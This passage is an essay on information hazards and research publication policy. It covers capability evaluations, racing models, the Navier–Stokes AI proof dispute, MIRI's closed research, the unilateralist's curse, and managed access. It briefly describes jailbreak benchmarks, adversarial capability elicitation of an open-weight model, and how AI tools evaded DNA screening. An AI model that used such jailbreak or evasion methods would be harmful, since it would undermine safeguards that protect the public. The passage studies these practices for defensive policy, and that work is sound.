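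Researchers have often published their results and withheld the rest of their work. The Virology Capabilities Test, from 2025, asks 322 questions about practical problems in virus laboratories. OpenAI's o3 model answered 43.8% correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to suit their own specialities. The paper reports these scores, but the questions are not public. Publishing such a score still creates an attention hazard, because everyone learns from it that a publicly available model can outperform specialists. It also gives officials and companies a strong reason to add safeguards, a case they would have had trouble making with a secret score.

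OpenAI came close to Shevlane's fourth category in August 2025. Before releasing an open-weight model, it trained a private version to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, to see how capable an attacker could make it. That version did worse than o3, which helped persuade the company to release the original model. OpenAI published the finding but did not release the altered version.

As of 2026, companies usually report such tests in a "system card", a long document released with a new model. It gives scores and conclusions for each type of danger but generally omits the most sensitive questions and prompts. Since January 2026, a California law has required the largest developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, which they may redact to protect public safety. Companies that have signed the European Union's code of practice also send fuller reports to EU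 officials.

Anthropic divided its information in a similar way on 7 April 2026, when it announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious flaws in widely used software. According to Ding, the company restricted access to the model, started a project to help defenders repair the flaws, and privately sent details of unrepaired ones to the people responsible for the software. But the announcement also included benchmark scores, so competitors learned how capable the model was. OpenAI's Sam Altman called the presentation "fear-based marketing". OpenAI expanded its own programme for trusted security researchers soon afterwards, but that programme had been running since February, and there is no public evidence that Anthropic's announcement prompted the expansion.

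Shevlane and colleagues had expected this difficulty, since a model that is good at dangerous tasks is usually good at other things too. They suggested that companies promptly tell each other about unexpected misbehaviour, which reveals less about a product. For dangerous abilities, companies would report only that a model had passed a high threshold, and withhold the details until the model's release.

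### Does knowing a rival's strength make a race more dangerous?

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found that a company that learns it is behind will cut corners to catch up only in some kinds of race. That risk is the usual argument for keeping test results from competitors.

In their model, two countries compete to build a powerful technology that could cause a disaster for both. Each has a research capability x and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1, which is the chance of avoiding disaster if that country wins. Safety slows a country down, so its performance is x − s. If one country's performance exceeds the other's by d, its chance of winning is

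1 / (1 + e^(−m × d))

The number m is the race's *decisiveness*. A small lead helps little when m is low, since luck then matters a lot, but it nearly guarantees victory when m is high.

Suppose two equally capable countries both choose a safety level of 0.8, and neither sees any value in the other winning. Each has a 50% chance of winning and then an 80% chance of avoiding disaster, so its chance of a good outcome is 40%. If m is 1 and one country cuts safety to 0.6, its chance of winning rises only to 55%, and its chance of a good outcome falls to 33%. If m is 10, the same cut raises its chance of winning to 88% and its chance of a good outcome to 53%, so it cuts safety, and its rival then has the same incentive.

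Information about rivals' capabilities can make a technology race safer or more dangerous. Two countries that learn they are far apart compete less, because the leader has room to be careful and the other has little hope of catching up. Countries that learn they are close may cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness is high. Otherwise, the calming effect of learning about a wide gap is larger. They cite the atomic bomb as an example of harm caused by ignorance. Albert Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

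This corrects an influential 2016 result by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, who concluded that teams racing to build AI could be in more danger if they knew each other's capabilities. Their model, summarised in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), compares teams that know nothing, only their own capability, or everyone's. It assumes that the team with the best performance always wins, which is the most decisive race possible. An earlier version of the newer study, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, points out that their warning about public information holds only in highly decisive races.

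It isn't clear which kind of race AI is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a technology builds on an existing one and everyone can see how resources turn into progress, which is roughly what the scaling laws showed. The leading companies' models also score close together on public tests, and information makes races worse when they are close. But competitors caught up with o1 within months and OpenAI did not lose its business, so small leads have not decided much so far. A company might still behave recklessly if it believed, as some of the essays on superintelligence suggest, that the first to build superintelligence wins everything.

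Secrecy can also make it harder for companies to slow down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms approach a dangerous threshold together and find it harder to keep to a slower pace when capabilities are hidden. A company is unlikely to hold back if it can't tell whether its competitor is doing the same.

In Ding's model of safety warnings, policies that encourage companies to report dangers can also have a hidden effect on competitors. Advanced laboratories lose more when a rival speeds up, so they stay silent more often. Suppose, using invented numbers, that three-quarters of the laboratories that find a hazard are advanced, and that a rival speeds up only if it thinks there is at least an even chance that the laboratory giving the warning is advanced. When a rival speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses 4 units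 and any other laboratory loses 2. The cost of preparing a warning is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10 units.

| Benefit to a laboratory from warning | Advanced laboratories that warn | Other laboratories that warn | Warnings that make the rival speed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 12% | 40% |
| 3 | 6% | 18% | 60% |

Raising the benefit from 2 to 3, perhaps with a government subsidy, produces 50% more warnings but more than doubles the number of accelerations. An official who looked only at the warnings would miss this, because half of them come from advanced laboratories in both cases. In the same model, adding a confidential channel alongside public warnings makes a rival less likely to respond to each public warning. The model assumes a single, perfectly calculating rival, so the direction of these effects is more believable than their size.

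### The Navier–Stokes dispute

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem is the clearest recent example of a competitor reacting to news of progress. A $1 million prize is offered for settling whether the equations of fluid flow can ever "blow up", meaning that a smooth flow reaches infinite speed. Most specialists looked for an answer with computer simulations, but Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, developed a method that adds an outside force to the fluid. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that by 2023 they had used it on the simpler Euler equations, which leave out friction. However, the prize problem requires a smooth force, and theirs was not smooth.

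Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working in a private capacity, set out to fix this with AI tools, including OpenAI's Codex. On 15 August 2026 they succeeded for the Euler equations. They planned to spend some weeks writing a readable version before publishing.

OpenAI says in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that it heard rumours on 1 September that two of the prize problems had been solved. OpenAI had begun training a powerful new model four days earlier, and it set the model to work on every open prize problem. About 100 AI agents solved a version of the Euler problem in roughly 50 hours. OpenAI then moved more agents to Navier–Stokes, and a group of about 10,000 found a blowup on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. Buckmaster and Alpöge rushed to release their own results on 7 September, and OpenAI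 announced its proof the next day.

The rumour that the pair had solved Navier–Stokes was wrong, but nobody disputes that it prompted OpenAI's effort. "We were curious if ours could do it too," Altman wrote in a post quoted in Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*. The dispute is over whether OpenAI also learned which approach to take. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports Buckmaster's allegation that the company heard of the pair's progress and adopted their method. Buckmaster said almost nobody else he knew of was trying a smooth force. He wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI had used his data and was not accusing anyone, but he called for an independent investigation.

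OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of Buckmaster and Alpöge's work before publication, and some evidence supports its account. The official problem has four versions, two of which allow a smooth outside force, and OpenAI says it gave all four to separate groups of agents. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, so they could have found the Madrid papers themselves. The agents' Euler proof used no outside force, unlike Buckmaster and Alpöge's.

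But Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's. OpenAI's statements also changed. On 8 September it said that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it couldn't rule this out. The next day, according to Smithsonian Magazine (2026), the company said it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts over the previous two months to have influenced the system. That period covers the August breakthrough but not the whole project, which had lasted most of a year. The public evidence doesn't settle whether OpenAI got anything beyond the rumour.

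The rumour probably brought the answer forward by weeks, since OpenAI would surely have tried its new model on famous problems before long. On 20 November, less than 11 weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) announced in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that Buckmaster and Alpöge had proved a Navier–Stokes blowup with no outside force, again with a great deal of help from AI. Competition may have made them work faster, but they probably didn't need OpenAI's proof to find their strategy, which specialists already expected to succeed.

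### Are ideas worth more when AI can pursue them in days?

Tao (2026), a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, thinks promising problems have become the scarce resource. AI can now solve many hard problems, but nobody can tell in advance which ones, partly because AI companies don't publish their failures. Even a rumour of progress on a problem is therefore a valuable clue about which problems to give AI agents.

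Speed also makes a late leak more damaging. Suppose a team needs a year to turn an idea into a result, and a competitor hears about it with one month to go. A competitor who also needs a year will finish 11 months after the team, but one who needs four days will finish almost four weeks before it. In the past, a team that was nearly finished could safely be careless about rumours, but that is no longer true in mathematics.

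Cheaper AI could eventually reduce the value of a hint. If there are 20 plausible approaches and each costs $5 million to try, knowing the right one saves up to $95 million. If each costs $5,000, the hint saves up to $95,000, and a company could just try them all. OpenAI's agents used several million dollars' worth of computing, according to Quanta Magazine, and the company told reporters that a customer would have paid $15 million. At that price a hint is still worth having. Buckmaster (2026), in *Mathematics is a subject for the young*, expects that many more people will soon have access to computing on this scale. That would reduce the need for hints but allow far more people to act on one.

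Mathematics is unusually easy for AI agents because they can do all the work on computers and software can check the answer. The same is true of much of cryptography, where AI agents helped outsiders improve on Google's secret code-breaking circuits within months. A better way to train AI models is harder to test because it may require expensive training runs, and work on viruses or brain scanning still requires a laboratory. Where agents can do everything, withholding the details of a discovery offers little protection once the idea is public, because the agents can work out the details themselves.

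Tao worries that researchers will respond by no longer sharing promising directions at all. Secrecy might have protected Buckmaster and Alpöge's lead. But if Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had been equally secretive, both Buckmaster and Alpöge and OpenAI's agents would have lacked the published work that their proofs relied on.

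## How authors and institutions decide what to publish

Authors whose work could help someone do harm have more at stake than mathematicians who keep a promising direction to themselves, mostly to protect their credit for it. Few of these authors have time to rethink the problem for every paper, so they tend to follow a general rule. Some publish by default and others withhold by default, making exceptions only when they see a strong reason. Some review each case on its merits, and some show the work to a few trusted experts before deciding.

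### The competing rules

AI researchers argued for publishing by default in 2019, after OpenAI began its staged release of GPT-2. A team at the University of Washington had built Grover, a model that writes fake news, to help people understand and detect the threat. The team argued that malicious people could easily build their own version, that defenders need to know what an attack looks like, and that hiding a weakness is poor protection. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) point out in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that these arguments come from computer security, where they often hold because programmers can repair most flaws within weeks.

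Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI's delay in releasing a model because he thought such models were not dangerous. When his own team released one, he said that they were dangerous and that this was a reason for more openness. He favoured openness both times, so his view of the danger can't have had much influence on his conclusion.

Neel Nanda gave a better argument for openness in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (Hobbhahn and Chan, 2023), which collected the views of several researchers. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks work internally. Its findings could make AI safer but could also help companies build more powerful AI. Nanda thought trying to predict such indirect effects was paralysing, and that choosing the right research mattered more than deciding what to publish. In his view, if publishing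 a result would do harm, the researcher should probably have worked on something else. The American biosecurity board had reached a similar view about flu experiments in 2012. This advice is harder to follow for a feasibility study, because the researchers may not know how easy the technology is to build until they have finished.

Hobbhahn and Chan prefer to weigh how much each piece of research helps safety against how much it helps developers build stronger systems. They would show the riskiest work to a few trusted people first and publish the rest widely. They argue that a handful of decisions will have most of the impact, so an author who has published five minor papers without harm has learned little about the risk of publishing a major sixth. They also suspect that the findings most useful for safety will be the most useful for building stronger AI, which would make them the hardest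 for reviewers to judge.

Consulting experts before publishing helps because an author can share information with more people later but can't take it back. The scientists who investigated mirror bacteria consulted specialists for nearly three years before publishing. The choice of experts matters more than the number, since the 30 or so people at the 2019 meeting in Virginia included no immunologist.

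### MIRI's closed research programme

MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, made the best-known attempt to withhold research by default. In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018) announced that MIRI would keep most of its results internal unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

Soares used two comparisons to explain the risk. Interval arithmetic, which keeps track of rounding errors, makes a computer's answers more trustworthy but no faster, so publishing something like it would be harmless. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to developing the programs that can. Soares could not tell which of the two MIRI's ideas would resemble, and expected that finding out might take years.

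He also thought secrecy would help the researchers think. When they expected to publish, they shied away from ideas that might turn out to be dangerous. In closed retreats they reported thinking more freely, because they could have an idea first and worry about releasing it later. The evidence for this benefit came from the impressions of people who had chosen the policy.

Soares expected substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit, raise money and get useful criticism, and other researchers might waste time rediscovering its results.

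Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the main closed project had "largely failed". The team had hoped to find new foundations for AI that people could understand and control, and had moved too slowly. Donors had given so much that year that MIRI skipped its usual winter fundraiser, so money wasn't the problem. Soares did not know whether the team had carried out the plan badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong. The failure therefore doesn't show that secrecy was a mistake. But because the details stayed private, outsiders couldn't help work out which explanation was right, and another team could unknowingly repeat the error.

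Most of MIRI's other research was also closed by default in 2020. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it was putting policy and public communication ahead of research, and said that being candid about its views was generally a good default. The two policies are largely compatible, because an institute can speak openly about danger while keeping its technical results private.

Soares still favoured a version of the closed approach in 2023. He told Hobbhahn and Chan that, ideally, a large community of researchers would share results freely with each other but with nobody else, and promise not to use them to build more powerful AI. Nobody has built such a community. A commenter who also wanted less publication admitted that they mostly meant keeping work inside a single research group, because they had no better idea.

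The AI company Conjecture has an *Information Hazard Policy* for single groups. Conjecture labels every internal project secret, private or public, and worries mainly about findings that would bring AGI closer. Staff on a secret project may tell colleagues only that their work is secret. If outsiders ask, staff should admit that the policy exists and explain the reasons for it. This is a sensible way to limit distrust, although outsiders still cannot check the reasons.

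### Weighing attackers against defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe offer a more systematic way to review a case. They ask whether publishing a result would help people who want to misuse it more than it would help people trying to stop them.

An author starts by estimating how much a paper would help attackers. This depends on whether they would read and understand it, and whether it contains everything they need or only a small part. Defensive work can also help attackers, since a detector's design may show how to evade it.

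The author then considers whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from each other. Experts may not need the paper and beginners may not be able to use it, so the people who gain most are in between, in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". Different parts of a publication help different readers. A new insight helps a strong team that had narrowly missed it, code helps a weaker team, and a finished AI model helps people who could not afford to train one.

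Shevlane and Dafoe reject the common excuse that somebody else will publish soon, and say authors should ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. Joliot's group in Paris used the excuse in 1939, and if every laboratory had reasoned the same way, no pact to withhold results could have worked. But an author who can't influence the other laboratories will only delay a result briefly by staying silent. Asking what the whole field should do can therefore help a journal write good rules, but it is a poor way to estimate the effect of a single paper.

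Similarly, a warning helps defenders little if they already know about the danger, and more if it leads new people to work on a solution.

Finally, the author has to consider whether a fix exists and how hard it would be to distribute. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight. But when a researcher showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, the only complete fix was to stop using master keys, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Nuclear technology is worse still, because a design for enriching uranium doesn't help anyone protect themselves from a bomb.

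Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that publishing AI research will reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Many AI attacks exploit ordinary social habits, which are hard to change. For example, criminals used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone. The attack worked because people recognise each other by voice, a habit they would not want to give up.

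The analysis covers deliberate misuse, and leaves out the general benefits of science and wider effects such as military instability. It therefore misses the people who mattered most in several of the cases above, such as Altman and Musk, who did not intend to hurt anyone when they read about superintelligence. In an appendix, Shevlane and Dafoe suggest extending their method to careless users, and note that researchers could then fix the technology before releasing it. Such fixes help when the product is faulty, but a feasibility roadmap can do harm by persuading a careful, well-meaning person to start building. Such a reader could also become a defender, as Kate Adamala did when she went from trying to build a mirror cell to warning against it. Counting attackers and defenders as two fixed groups would have missed that change, which was the main benefit of telling her.

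### The unilateralist's curse

An author can weigh all this carefully and still make a mistake. The risk grows when several people hold the same information, because any one of them can release it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this makes harmful releases too likely even if everyone involved means well.

Suppose *N* people can each publish a document that would do more harm than good, and each has an independent chance *p* of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one publishes is

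1 − (1 − p)^N

If five people each independently have a 20% chance of error, the chance that at least one of them errs is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. The group can make the wrong decision without anyone being reckless, because the most optimistic person decides whether to publish.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position act alone less often. They can share their reasoning and try to agree. If that fails, someone who is the only one in favour of going ahead can treat the others' doubts as evidence and demand a stronger case first. Or everyone can keep their own opinion but let the group decide, for example by majority vote. When consulting the others would spread the secret, a person can try to imagine how the others would vote.

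Voting works well when most people judge correctly, but makes things worse when the group shares a bias. The table shows the chance of publication when five people judge independently.

| Who decides | Harmful document, each person has a 20% chance of approving | Useful document, each has an 80% chance of approving | Useful document, each has only a 40% chance of approving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can publish | 67% | Almost 100% | 92% |
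| Majority vote | 6% | 94% | 32% |
| Anyone can veto | Almost 0% | 33% | 1% |

A majority vote by a review committee cuts the chance of a harmful release from 67% to 6%, and it rarely blocks useful documents if the members are usually right. If most members are too cautious, it blocks about two-thirds of useful documents. Giving every member a veto makes a harmful release very unlikely, but it blocks two-thirds of useful documents even when each member is right 80% of the time.

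Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, may be a case where deferring to his colleagues would have been a mistake. Most of those with access to the papers presumably opposed releasing them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the lone dissenters who were right and forget those who were wrong. They also suggest that a wider group, including the public, might have voted for the leak.

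That reply raises the question of who should vote. If only people able to build a technology have a say, the vote leaves out everyone who thought it was a bad idea and never learned how to build it. A poll of brain emulation researchers on whether to promote brain emulation would have this problem.

The 67% figure also holds only if the five people make independent mistakes. If they have all read the same flawed study, they may all make the same mistake. The chance of a harmful release is then closer to 20%, but a vote would not reduce it.

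### The case for open assessment

Small groups often miss their own mistakes, which is the best reason to let outsiders check their work. Nobody outside the MAUD Committee could correct its mistake about plutonium, because its report was secret. Trail of Bits found bugs in Google's code-breaking proof within weeks, which was possible only because Google had published the program that checked the proof.

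Openness also helps people agree to hold back from risky research. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where scientists agreed on guidelines. Researchers couldn't have kept to the pause without knowing which work it covered and why.

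Funders need the same information. The brief early warnings about mirror organisms did not stop public agencies from funding work towards creating them. The agencies needed a thorough assessment that their advisers could check.

Some people who say their work is too dangerous to publish also benefit from saying so. OpenAI cited both safety and competition when it withheld the details of GPT-4, and no outsider could tell how much each reason counted. A company can also exaggerate a danger to make its product look powerful. If the public can't check such claims, people may stop believing the true ones. Shevlane and Dafoe add that outsiders can't hold laboratories to account without some view of what they are doing.

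Secrecy also leads researchers to repeat each other's mistakes. This can be an advantage when it slows a dangerous technology, as it may have when German physicists mismeasured how much carbon absorbs neutrons and nobody corrected them. But it also slows people working on defences.

These arguments are strongest for findings about consequences and weakest for methods. A reader can judge whether an accident would be disastrous without learning how to build the machine, but checking that the machine would work may require almost the same details as building it.

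### Managed access

Managed access is meant to let qualified people check those details without making them public. Nobody had a system for doing this when the H5N1 papers came out in 2012. A study led by Microsoft produced one in 2025.

In late 2023, researchers began testing whether AI tools for designing proteins could get past the software that DNA suppliers use to check orders. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, found that the software could not reliably detect redesigned versions of harmful proteins. They worked with four DNA companies on fixes that greatly improved detection.

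The researchers followed the practice of coordinated disclosure and kept the problem confidential until companies had widely adopted the repairs. They then had to decide how much to publish. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, some of the officials and biosecurity experts they consulted wanted everything in the open so that others could repeat the work, while others wanted restraint. The journal Science published the paper in October 2025 and accepted an arrangement with several safeguards for the rest:

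- Researchers sort the data and code into tiers, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software.
- Anyone who wants restricted material applies to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit organisation, and states their identity, employer and purpose.
- A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality.
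- IBBIS can release material once the risk has passed, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS closes.

Microsoft also gave IBBIS an endowment to run the system permanently. This matters because a restricted archive is useless to honest researchers if nobody is left to answer their requests. But it also means the authors' side funded the organization that controls access, so a critic of the study might reasonably want someone else to control it.

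The case suited managed access unusually well because the researchers had a fix, a handful of companies could install it, and the most sensitive material consisted of files that a committee could restrict. But the general finding, that AI can disguise a dangerous protein, is public, and the researchers used open-source tools, so a skilled attacker might be able to repeat some of the work without applying for access.

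MLCommons, a group that develops tests for AI systems, adopted similar rules in 2026 for a test of "jailbreaks", prompts written to make an AI system answer requests it would normally refuse. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) explain how they chose and scored the attacks and give overall results. They withhold the prompts, templates, code and detailed settings, but keep the evidence for authorised auditors and trusted researchers to review. They also consulted industry partners and others before release.

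Withholding the prompts also keeps developers from using them to train a model to pass the test without making it safer in general. However, most readers must then trust the scores. Consulting industry before release can catch a dangerous detail, but the companies consulted may have an interest in how the results look, so it's worth having auditors who don't work for them.

Both groups had options between releasing everything and releasing nothing. Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, sets out eight levels of availability for AI research, from a bare idea through a detailed paper and a trained model to a finished product. Each successive level requires less skill from the reader. A roadmap has no product to withhold, but its authors can similarly choose how much of each part to release.

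### An imaginary roadmap, part by part

Suppose three researchers have written a roadmap for a machine that nobody has built. About ten laboratories could make a serious attempt to build it, and an accident with the finished machine could kill many people. The draft covers the risks, the thresholds at which the work becomes dangerous, a timeline, a ranked list of bottlenecks, a budget, and a list of people to hire. If the researchers publish by default, they would release all of it. Under a policy like MIRI's, they would release only the parts with a clear safety benefit. A case-by-case review would probably lead to different decisions for different parts.

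The authors should publish the risks. Laboratories, funders and officials need to know them to decide whether the machine is worth building, and a description of an accident is little help to someone trying to build it. The authors should leave out any remark about how easily someone could turn the machine into a weapon, the kind of remark Zawahiri noticed.

Authors should usually publish the thresholds too. Laboratories need to know the thresholds to avoid crossing them, and regulators can't fairly punish a laboratory for crossing one it didn't know about. However, a threshold can become a target, as the goals in the American quantum computing roadmap did for grant applicants. Authors can reduce this risk by tying each threshold to a consequence, such as an inspection, so that reaching it is less attractive.

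Whether to publish the timeline depends on what defenders would do with it. Organisations replacing their encryption need a date to work towards. If defenders have no work to finish by a certain date, publishing an early one mainly alarms rivals. A wide range of dates, with an explanation of what would change it, is usually enough. The authors have to include the earliest date they believe in, or they would mislead the officials who rely on the range, but they don't have to publish the plan for meeting that date.

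The ranked bottlenecks are the hardest part to decide on. They show a builder what to work on first, but also show officials which equipment to control. The authors could give the full ranking to vetted officials and safety researchers, and publish an unranked list of the few steps that nobody should take. Even that list reveals which steps matter. Before publishing it, they should privately ask specialists, including some with no wish to build the machine, how much of it the ten laboratories already know.

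A rough budget helps officials judge who could afford the machine, while an itemised one is close to a grant application. The authors may be tempted to publish the total if it is discouragingly high and leave it out if it is low. If other authors did the same, readers would learn to treat a missing total as a sign that the machine was cheap. A safer approach is for the field to set a rule before anyone knows the total, such as always giving totals to officials and never publishing them.

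The hiring list should not appear at all. It would obviously help with recruiting, has almost no value to the public, and could expose the people on it to pressure or threats. The authors may still want to keep it, because the people best able to build the machine are also the ones to consult about its dangers.

Authors need to review the parts of a roadmap together as well as separately, because readers can combine them. A threshold, a date and a mention of one expensive instrument may together reveal the main bottleneck. Before releasing the public version, the authors should ask someone who hasn't seen the full draft to try to reconstruct the missing parts using a privately run AI model. If that person succeeds within a few days, a competent laboratory probably could too.
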